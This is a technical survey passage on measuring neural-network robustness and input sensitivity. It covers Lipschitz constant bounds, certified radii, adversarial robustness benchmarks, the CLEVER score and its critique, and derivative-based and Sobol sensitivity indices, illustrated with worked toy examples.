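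## Measuring the worst case: Lipschitz constants and distance to a changed decision

Computing a worst-case metric means finding the most damaging change to an input or bounding its effect. Lipschitz constants bound how far the outputs can move, while adversarial distance and robust accuracy describe how easily the predicted class changes. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for large networks, so almost every published value is a bound or an estimate, and readers need to know whether it is above or below the true value.

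### Global and local Lipschitz constants

Over a region X of the input space, the Lipschitz constant of a network f is

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖,

where x and y are any two different points in X, and sup (the supremum) is the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds. The constant is global if X contains every possible input and local if X is smaller, usually a ball around one input. Lengths are usually Euclidean, but the definition works with any norm.

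If X is convex, L equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in X, because the straight line from x to y stays inside X and no small step along it can be stretched by more than that norm. A ReLU network has no Jacobian on the boundaries between its linear regions. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses the generalised Jacobian there, which is the set of Jacobians of the neighbouring regions and all their weighted averages.

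Automatic differentiation can return the wrong derivative at these boundaries. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has a derivative of 1. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that a ReLU network with randomly drawn weights has zero probability of having this problem.

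In the running example, the Jacobian is diag(2, 1) where both inputs are positive. It is diag(2, 0) where only the first is positive, diag(0, 1) where only the second is positive, and zero elsewhere. The global constant is therefore 2. Within 0.5 of (−1, 1), the first ReLU is always off and the second always on, so the local constant there is 1.

These values are for the logits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, where earlier work had used 1, so the constant for the probabilities is at most half the constant for the logits.

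### Why the exact value is hard to compute

A network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs and weight matrices M₁ and M₂ has a Jacobian of the form M₂DM₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Finding L means searching the patterns of ones and zeros that inputs can produce for the one that gives the Jacobian the largest spectral norm. With 100 ReLUs there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

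Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether L is below a given number is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore do this for every network unless P = NP. In their proof, they choose weight matrices that turn the question into minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Such a function has its minimum at a corner, and the number of corners doubles with every added dimension. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the question may still be easy for particular networks.

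Jordan and Dimakis showed that, for two other norms, even a rough approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network's description. Assuming P ≠ NP would probably be enough, because the proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of unconnected points in a graph, which is just as hard to approximate under that assumption. Scaman and Virmaux's result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

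### A lower bound from sampled points

The spectral norm of the Jacobian at any one point can't exceed L, so the largest norm over a sample of points is a lower bound on L. Adding points can raise this bound but never lower it.

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without building the whole Jacobian J. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length one and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that J stretches most, and ‖Jv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close, but stopping early still gives a lower bound.

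Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated the Lipschitz constant using the maximum Jacobian norm over training images. They also tried the steepest slope between pairs of data points, but this requires comparing every pair and gave worse estimates. They warn against drawing conclusions about the Lipschitz constant from the mean Jacobian norm, because it can be much smaller than the maximum.

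Even a lower bound takes a lot of computation on large datasets. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimated that processing all the images would take nearly as much computation as a full training run, so they used 200,000 images for ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and 50,000 for a vision transformer.

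### An upper bound from the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a layer's weight matrix has a constant equal to its spectral norm. For a network with K layers this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂.

A residual block adds its input to the output of some layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the constant of those layers. The calculation needs no data and covers every possible input. But power iteration approaches each spectral norm from below, so a product computed with too few steps may be too small to be an upper bound.

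Scaman and Virmaux explain why the product is usually too large. It equals L only if each layer's most-stretched output, after passing through the ReLUs, points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend to be misaligned. If they were random and each layer had one dominant direction, every layer of ReLUs would reduce the true stretch by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so the product would be about π⁴, or nearly 100, times too large.

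The product can even differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. In the running example it is 2 × 1 = 2, which is exact. Halving the second hidden neuron's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, but the matrices become diag(2, 0.5) and diag(1, 2), and the product rises to 4.

Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm, SeqLip, tightens the bound by treating each pair of neighbouring layers together and searching for the ReLU pattern that aligns them best. It can try every pattern for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which came within 1 per cent of the optimum wherever they could check. Because gradient ascent can miss the best pattern, its result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

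### How far apart the two bounds are

Khromov and Singh checked the bounds against a dense search on a small problem. They trained a fully connected ReLU classifier on three overlapping classes of points in a square until it classified every training point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 over the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the square. The second value is also a lower bound, but it is probably close to the true constant because the input has only two dimensions. The bound from the training points was 94 per cent of that value, and the product of the layer norms was 389.1, or 2.7 times that value. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and many training points lay close to those boundaries.

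For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, because the product grows exponentially with depth.

To test whether the lower bound was much too low, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms and measured the norm at a million blends of them, using the smaller ResNet18. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the lower bound describes the network's behaviour on and between real images. The network could still be steeper at inputs that such blends never reach, and an attacker would search for those inputs.

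The choice of bound can also change a comparison. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of MNIST. With hidden layers of 256 neurons, training raised the lower bound 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, it raised the lower bound 40-fold but the upper bound only 10-fold. Someone who looked only at the upper bound would conclude that the extra width had greatly reduced the growth in sensitivity during training.

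### Tighter upper bounds from semidefinite programs

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It bounds L by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The method starts from the fact that when the input to a ReLU changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much.

Suppose the input of a network with one hidden layer changes by Δx and the hidden neurons' outputs change by Δh. For every neuron i,

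Δhᵢ (Δhᵢ − (W₁Δx)ᵢ) ≤ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative number τᵢ and looks for the smallest L for which, for all Δx and Δh,

‖W₂Δh‖² − L²‖Δx‖² ≤ 2 Σᵢ τᵢ Δhᵢ (Δhᵢ − (W₁Δx)ᵢ).

The right-hand side is never positive for changes that the network can actually produce, so the output change ‖W₂Δh‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. Because both sides are quadratic, the condition is equivalent to

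[ −L²I   W₁ᵀT ; TW₁   W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] having no positive eigenvalues,

where T is the diagonal matrix of the τᵢ and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.

In the running example, the condition splits into one inequality per neuron. The first neuron requires L² ≥ 4τ₁²/(2τ₁ − 1). The right-hand side is smallest at τ₁ = 1, which gives L ≥ 2. The second neuron requires only L ≥ 1, so the bound is 2. In the rescaled network, where the product of the norms was 4, the second neuron still requires only L ≥ 1, now with τ₂ = 4. The bound stays at 2 because the multipliers compensate for the rescaling.

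LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the problem soon becomes too large for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits it into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, each passing a matrix to the next. The amount of computation then grows linearly with depth. The paper reports speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a closed-form expression.

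Their method also gives local bounds. Within a small ball around an input, many ReLUs never switch, so their slope is fixed at 0 or 1 and the bound need not allow for the full range between them. Xu and Sivaranjani narrow the slope ranges layer by layer. The results remain strict upper bounds, and they approach the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre as the ball shrinks. Around (−1, 1) in the running example, the narrower ranges would reduce the bound from 2 to 1.

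One can sometimes prove that such a bound is exact for a single input. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe ReLUs more precisely than by their slopes alone, and derive a test that can confirm that the resulting upper bound equals the local constant. Because their programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

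Fast-Lip, another local method that Luo and colleagues review, avoids semidefinite programs. It bounds each ReLU's input over the ball and sorts the ReLUs into those that are always on, always off or undecided. For each entry of the gradient, it then sets the undecided ReLUs to whichever states make that entry largest. This gives an upper bound and takes little computation, but the bound is loose if many ReLUs are undecided, because different entries may require the same ReLU to be in different states.

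### Exact values for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm LipMIP computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly for ReLU networks with one output. It uses mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Linear inequalities tie this variable to the ReLU's input and to the derivative that passes back through it, so the search covers only on/off patterns that some input produces.

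LipMIP measures input changes by the largest change to any one coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm) or by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm). In the running example, the difference between the two logits has gradient (2, −1) near (1, 1), so its Lipschitz constant there is √5 ≈ 2.236 for Euclidean input changes. For the ℓ∞ norm it is 3, because both inputs can change by the full amount at once.

The running time is exponential in the worst case, but solvers are typically much faster. If the user stops the solver early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to scale to the largest image classifiers. They see its main use as a reference for checking faster estimators on networks small enough for both.

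### From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed radius

A limit on how far the logits move becomes a guarantee about the predicted class once it is compared with the margin. Let c be the predicted class, j any other class and m the margin. The difference between the two logits, f_c − f_j, is the product of f with a vector that has a 1 in position c, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2. If the input changes by δ, the logits move by at most L‖δ‖, so the difference changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The difference starts at m or more, and class j can overtake class c only after it has fallen to zero. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

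‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L).

For input and output changes measured in the ℓ_p norm, Luo and colleagues prove the same result with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2.

In the running example m = 1 and L = 2, so the guaranteed radius is 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354. The prediction changes at the line 2x₁ = x₂, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 1.2), so the exact distance is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. The guarantee holds, but its radius is 21 per cent shorter than the exact distance. This is because it allows for both logits moving towards each other at the full rate L, whereas the input change that moves the first logit fastest doesn't move the second.

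A Lipschitz constant for the logit difference itself avoids this loss. In this example the constant is √5, and the guaranteed radius of 1/√5 is exact. With many classes, each rival class needs its own constant.

Unlike L alone, the guaranteed radius doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, because multiplying them by ten multiplies both m and L by ten. But any error in L changes the radius by the same factor, so an upper bound on L that is 40 orders of magnitude too high makes the radius 40 orders of magnitude too short. A lower bound on L is worse, because it makes the radius too long and the guarantee fails.

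A local constant can guarantee a much larger radius than the global one. At (−1, 1) the network predicts the second class with a margin of 1. The global constant again guarantees a radius of 0.354, while the local constant of 1 guarantees 0.707. The nearest point where the logits are equal is at a distance of 1. A constant that holds only within a ball of radius R can't guarantee anything beyond R, so the guaranteed radius is the smaller of R and m/(√2 L). Increasing R may also increase L, which lowers the second limit, so the best R is where the two limits are equal.

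### Adversarial distance and robust accuracy

The guarantee is a lower bound on the adversarial distance. An attack, which is an algorithm that searches for a small change that alters the prediction, can provide an upper bound, because the adversarial distance is no longer than any such change it finds. In the running example, an attack that only lowers x₁ succeeds at x₁ = 0.5, after a change of length 0.5. The exact distance of 0.447 lies between this value and the guaranteed 0.354.

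Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose adversarial distance is greater than ε, the permitted perturbation length. Plotting robust accuracy against ε shows the whole distribution of adversarial distances among the correctly classified inputs.

The exact value is again NP-hard to compute, even for networks with one layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020). Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound. For example, if (1, 1) belongs to the first class, the network is not robust there at ε = 0.47, but the attack that only lowers x₁ fails, so the input is counted as robust. Robust accuracy proved with guarantees is a lower bound. The network is robust at the same point at ε = 0.4, but the guarantee only extends to 0.354. Croce and colleagues track only upper bounds in their public ranking because they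 consider them much tighter. Guarantees often severely understate the robustness of networks that weren't trained with them in mind.

To tighten the upper bound, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two follow the gradient of a loss, one looks for the smallest successful change, and the last needs no gradients. In 2021 the leading network for CIFAR-10 classified 92.23 per cent of clean images correctly and 66.58 per cent under AutoAttack. An additional attack lowered the best known upper bound to 66.56 per cent.

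Results are comparable only if they use the same norm and perturbation size. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench permits either a change of up to 8/255 of the full range in every pixel value or a change of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The first limit allows Euclidean lengths of up to 1.74, since an image has 3,072 values. RobustBench also excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, whose outputs are random, or which run an optimisation procedure for every prediction. Such networks often defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

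### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), designed to work for large networks and not depend on any particular attack. The score is the logit difference divided by an estimate of that difference's local Lipschitz constant.

The algorithm draws batches of random points in a ball of radius R around the input, computes the length of the logit difference's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. Extreme value theory shows that such maxima, once suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. The algorithm fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and takes its upper end as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The score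 is the logit difference divided by this estimate, or R if that is smaller. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and R = 5, which comes to 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class.

They compared the score with Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 ImageNet images, skipping misclassified ones. The table gives the results for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class, with changes to the image measured by Euclidean length.

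| Network | Mean length found by the attack | Mean CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

A CLEVER score larger than the perturbation in a successful attack can't be a lower bound on the adversarial distance. When the attack aimed at the least likely class, the score exceeded the perturbation for 25 per cent of the images with Inception-v3, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. For the ℓ∞ norm, the score was never larger than the attack's perturbation, but it was often much smaller. With random target classes, it averaged 0.002 on each of the three networks, compared with 0.010 to 0.012 for the better of two attacks. CLEVER therefore only estimates a lower bound, and its score for a given image may be above or below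 the true distance.

They also tested whether the maxima followed a reverse Weibull distribution, and could reject this for almost none of the images. However, a good fit to the sampled gradients gives no information about steep places that the samples missed. Nearly all the volume of a ball in 150,528 dimensions is close to its surface, so points drawn uniformly from it lie at a distance of almost 5 from the image, while the attack succeeded at about 0.6.

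### Uninformative gradients

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the score fails when gradients carry no information. In his example, a staircase function rounds every input to one of 255 steps per unit before it reaches a vulnerable network. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the step edges. Random points almost never land on an edge, so CLEVER gives the same score as it would for a constant network. In the running example with R = 5, the score would rise from 0.447 to 5, although the distance to a changed prediction would barely change.

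CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep ramps. The function then has a finite constant, and the ramps can be made so narrow that the chance of sampling one is as low as desired. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, for instance when a sigmoid neuron (one with a smooth, S-shaped activation) is so close to its limit that its gradient rounds to zero. Goodfellow points out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and CLEVER gives no warning when rounding makes its estimate wrong.

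Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created the score, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they compute gradients from the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect them. They also intend the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply a staircase function in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, because its output is close to its input.

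They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer network for ImageNet, with two input transformations that hide gradients. Hiding the gradients did not inflate the score. For random target classes, the mean score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 after reducing the input from eight to three bits per colour, and 0.278 after JPEG compression.

This answers the objection for a masking layer that the evaluator knows about and can replace. It doesn't help with saturated neurons deeper in the network or with masking that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a bound. An attack that needs no gradients is a useful check, since a successful change shorter than the CLEVER score proves the score is too high.

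The reply also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the gradient length b at the input and an estimate a of the largest curvature in the ball. The logit difference g then stays positive for changes shorter than (−b + √(b² + 2ag))/a. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 with random target classes, this score averaged 0.036, against 0.049 for the original score and 0.264 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Like the original score, it is not a guarantee, because the curvature is also estimated by sampling.

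### How far guarantees scale

The review by Luo and colleagues describes a trade-off between scalability, tightness and guarantees that affects all current methods. Products of spectral norms can be computed for very large networks but are usually too loose to be useful. CLEVER scales to ImageNet and often gives tight estimates, but without a guarantee. Semidefinite and mixed-integer programs give much stronger guarantees but need much more computation, and the exact methods remain limited to small networks. Xu and Sivaranjani's method raises this size limit for deep fully connected networks, but Luo and colleagues still list large architectures such as transformers among the open challenges.

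The standard attention layers in transformers have no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each element of a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of products between tokens, so the tokens affect both the values being averaged and the weights.

The smallest case of dot-product attention has two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, with all the layer's own weights equal to 1. The first output is px₁ + (1 − p)x₂, where p = 1/(1 + exp(x₁x₂ − x₁²)). At x₁ = 0, its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. This is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and 2,500.5 for x₂ = 100, and it grows without limit as x₂ increases. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention in general has no global Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh could therefore report only lower bounds for their vision transformer.

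Local Lipschitz constants do exist, because the derivative is bounded when the tokens are bounded. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues that covers all inputs within a given distance of zero. For large distances, the bound grows with the square of the distance and with the square root of the number of tokens. Anyone giving a guarantee for a transformer therefore has to state which inputs and sequence lengths it covers.

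Some researchers have changed the attention layer instead. Kim and colleagues compute the attention weights from distances between tokens rather than dot products, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the inputs but still grows with sequence length. LipsFormer, a transformer designed to have a bounded Lipschitz constant, rescales the vectors in its attention layers to length one. Luo and colleagues point out that its bound also depends on sequence length. These results apply only to networks built in this way, not to existing transformers with standard attention.

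Text needs a different definition of perturbation size, because a character can't change by 0.01. LipsLev, the only certified method for text that Luo and colleagues describe, counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It trains convolutional classifiers whose margin changes by at most 1 per edit, so if the margin is 3, fewer than three edits can't change the predicted class.

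## Measuring sensitivity to each input variable

Each column in a table usually has a meaning of its own, unlike a single pixel in an image. Someone who uses a network to predict diabetes from age, weight and blood sugar, for example, will want to know how strongly the prediction depends on each of them. One approach averages the derivative of the output with respect to a variable over the data. Another calculates how much of the output's variance comes from that variable. Both apply to one output at a time, such as a predicted price or the probability of one class.

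The main example in this section is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. A ReLU network can only approximate this function, but every score for the exact product is easy to calculate.

### Averaging derivatives over the data

The Jacobian norms in the earlier sections combine the derivatives for all inputs. A per-variable score summarises the derivative for one input, sⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ, across all data points, usually by its mean, mean absolute value, RMS or maximum absolute value.

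For the product x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂. Its mean is 0, its mean absolute value is 0.80 and its RMS is 1. Its maximum is unbounded and keeps growing with the sample size. The mean is 0 because raising x₁ lowers the output as often as it raises it, so anyone who looked only at the mean would conclude that x₁ had no effect. But the mean is the only one of the four metrics that shows the direction of an effect, so it is worth reporting alongside the RMS.

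Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) report both the mean and the standard deviation of the output's derivative with respect to each input in *NeuralSens*, a software package for computing sensitivity scores. They trained a small network on simulated data with y = x₁² − 0.5x₂ plus a little noise, and included a third input that had no effect on y. The derivative for x₁ had a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 2. For x₂, the mean was about −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0, and for x₃ both were close to 0. They interpret a standard deviation near zero as a linear effect and a larger one as a non-linear effect.

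A large standard deviation can also come from an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In the product, f is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂, but the slope changes with x₂, so the derivative for x₁ has a standard deviation of 1.

Pizarroso and colleagues also trained 50 networks at each of three sizes on the same data. The scores hardly varied between networks that had enough neurons to fit the data well. However, the inputs in this test were independent. If two inputs always rise and fall together, networks can divide an effect between them differently and still be equally accurate, so their derivatives may be very different.

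A derivative also depends on the variable's units, so recording age in months rather than years makes the derivative with respect to age 12 times smaller. Standardising the inputs before training or multiplying each derivative by the variable's standard deviation removes this dependence.

For a categorical input, it is better to switch the category and compare the outputs than to use the derivative. For example, if x can only be 0 or 1, the function ReLU(x − 0.5) has a derivative of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but its outputs for the two categories differ by 0.5. *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks* (Montaño and Palmer, 2003) proposed a method intended for both quantitative and discrete inputs.

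### How a choice of norm leads to each score

Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, derive three of the four summaries from one definition. They change variable j at each of the N data points by a small amount hᵢ, which can differ between points. They measure these changes with a p-norm, (Σ|hᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and the resulting output changes with a q-norm. The sensitivity is the largest possible ratio of the output norm to the input norm as the changes approach zero.

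If p is greater than q, the result is N^(1/α) times

M_α = ( (1/N) Σᵢ |sⱼ(xᵢ)|^α )^(1/α), with α = pq/(p − q).

If p is at most q, the result is the maximum absolute derivative. For example, when p and q are both 2, all the points share one budget, and the output changes most when the whole budget goes to the steepest point. When p is infinite, every point may move by the full permitted amount and α equals q, so q = 1 gives the mean absolute derivative and q = 2 gives the RMS. The signed mean doesn't belong to this family.

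M_α never falls as α increases. At low α it describes typical behaviour, and as α rises it gives more weight to the steepest points. If the curve of M_α against α starts low and then climbs, the variable matters little at most data points but a lot at a few.

According to the paper, a flat curve means that the variable has a linear effect. The proof assumes a smooth function, so it does not cover ReLU networks. For example, |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is nonlinear but has a flat curve at 1 because its slope is always 1 or −1. When the data are symmetric around zero, the signed mean is close to 0, which shows that the effect is not linear.

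The paper's main illustration is the function

y = x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1∛x₃,

with 50,000 data points and independent standard normal inputs. The RMS derivative ranks x₃ far below the other two. But the slope of a cube root is infinite at zero, so the curve for x₃ climbs rapidly once α exceeds 4. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues conclude that pruning inputs by their mean absolute or RMS derivative could discard a variable that matters greatly in one region.

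Pizarroso and colleagues found a milder version of this in a network trained on California house prices. Longitude had a higher average sensitivity than latitude, but latitude had the highest maximum. SHAP, a popular method that divides each individual prediction among the inputs, ranked both low and put the average number of bedrooms first. They trust the derivatives more than SHAP because a map shows that prices are highest around San Francisco and Los Angeles. The map is good evidence that location affects prices, but weaker evidence of how much this network relies on location.

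### Dividing the output's variance among the inputs

Derivatives describe tiny changes. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, instead let each variable move over its whole range. If V is the variance of the output, the first-order index of variable i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / V.

To calculate it, one averages the output over all the other variables at each value of xᵢ, and then measures how much this average varies with xᵢ. The total index is

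Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V.

The total index of xᵢ is the share of output variance that remains, on average, once every other input is known. With independent inputs, it equals the first-order index plus the shares of all interactions that involve xᵢ. A gap between the two indices is therefore a sign of interactions (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025).

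For the product, V is 1. At any fixed x₁ the output averages 0, because x₂ does, so the first-order index of x₁ is 0. At any fixed x₂ the output has variance x₂², which averages 1, so the total index of x₁ is 1. By symmetry, x₂ has the same two indices. All the variance comes from the interaction, and both total indices include all of it, so they add up to 2. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, derive the same result for normal inputs of any variance.

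These values depend on the input distribution as well as the function. If x₂ has a mean of 1 instead of 0, the first-order index of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5.

Some papers explain the total index as 1 minus the share of variance left when xᵢ stays at a fixed value. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026), which applies Sobol indices to a network used in turbulence simulations, uses this explanation. This explanation fails for the product. Fixing x₁ at 0 leaves no variance and gives an index of 1, while fixing it at 2 leaves a variance of 4 and gives −3. Averaging over all values of x₁ gives 0, which is the first-order index rather than the total index.

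The table compares the scores for the product and for the cube-root function, calculated from the formulas rather than from a sample.

| Function | Variable | Mean derivative | Mean absolute derivative | RMS derivative | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1∛x₃ | x₁ | 0 | 1.60 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
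| | x₃ | 0.08 | 0.08 | Infinite | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the cube-root function, x₁ and x₂ have the same RMS derivative, but x₂ contributes twice as much variance. The RMS derivative of x₃ is infinite in theory, but about 0.3 in a typical sample of 50,000 points. Yet x₃ accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the variance, because its slope is steep only in a tiny interval around zero. Replacing x₃ with its mean would cause a typical error of 0.09 in an output whose standard deviation is 2.45, so someone pruning inputs could safely drop x₃.

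Sobol indices don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, so *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends combining them with plots.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

The standard procedure starts with two independent random tables, A and B, each with N rows and one column for each of the d inputs. For each variable i, it builds a table Cᵢ by copying B and replacing column i with column i of A. The network then processes every row of every table, which takes N(d + 2) runs.

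Matching rows of A and Cᵢ have only variable i in common, so the covariance of their outputs, divided by V, estimates the first-order index. Matching rows of B and Cᵢ differ only in variable i, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs, divided by V, estimates the total index.

For the product, suppose a row of A is (a₁, a₂) and the matching row of B is (b₁, b₂). The row of C₁ is then (a₁, b₂). The outputs for A and C₁ multiply to a₁²a₂b₂, which averages 0. Half the squared difference between the outputs for B and C₁ is (b₁ − a₁)²b₂²/2, which averages 1. These two averages are the indices from the table.

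With eight inputs and N = 65,536, the procedure takes 655,360 runs, which is little computation for a small network. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it takes about three million runs even at N = 1,000. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) avoids needing so many runs by treating a few parameters of an image transformation, rather than the pixels, as the inputs. It fits a polynomial to the classifier's response and calculates the indices from the coefficients.

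Derivatives offer another way to reduce the work. For independent, normally distributed inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give the bound

Tᵢ ≤ σᵢ² νᵢ / V,

where σᵢ² is the variance of the input and νᵢ is its mean squared derivative. For the product, both sides equal 1. At each data point, backpropagation takes at most four to six times as much work as running the function once, however many inputs there are. If the bound for an input is close to zero, the input contributes almost no variance and can be fixed at a constant value.

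A large bound doesn't show that an input matters. In the cube-root function, x₃ has an infinite bound but a total index of 0.001. In one of Kucherenko and Iooss's test cases, which uses a similar bound for uniform inputs, the most important variable has a bound of 3.83 and a total index of 0.79. The bounds still rank the variables correctly in that case, but Kucherenko and Iooss warn that ranking by bound and ranking by total index can give very different results for highly non-linear functions. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that no such bound exists for some heavy-tailed inputs.

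### Sobol indices for a diabetes network

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) calculated Sobol indices for a network that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. The network has eight inputs, one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons and one output. They trained it on 500 patients, and it classified 82.5 per cent of 200 test patients correctly.

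Miao and Matveev used up to 65,536 quasi-random points, which cover the input space more evenly than random ones. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices. Blood pressure and insulin also had a very large influence on the first hidden layer, but their influence was weaker at the output. The confidence intervals narrowed as the sample grew from 128 points, and they concluded that even a network this small needs a large sample to separate the inputs clearly.

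To check the ranking, they retrained the network on only four inputs at a time. Test accuracy was about 80 per cent with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and about 69 per cent with the other four. The drop from 82.5 to 80 per cent is a difference of five patients and could easily be chance, while the gap between the two sets of four is about 22 patients. This is reasonable evidence that the top four inputs contain most of the useful information, but less direct evidence about the original network, because a retrained network may use its inputs differently.

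Three of the five patient records that Miao and Matveev print have an insulin value of 0, which presumably stands for a missing measurement. The index for insulin may therefore partly reflect whether a patient's insulin was measured.

### Correlated inputs

The sampling procedure mixes columns from two tables and so treats the inputs as independent. In the diabetes data, it could combine an age of 21 with a dozen pregnancies. In the California data, it could combine San Francisco's longitude with Los Angeles's latitude, which gives a point in the Pacific Ocean. So the indices depend partly on how the network behaves for inputs that can't occur.

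If the inputs are sampled from their real, correlated distribution, the indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares, and an input's first-order index can be larger than its total index, which is impossible with independent inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives the example of f = x₁ with a second input, x₂, that the function ignores. If both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the first-order index of x₂ is ρ² and its total index is 0. With ρ = 0.9, x₂ appears to explain 81 per cent of the variance because knowing x₂ helps predict x₁. The total index of x₁ is only 0.19, although x₁ alone determines the output.

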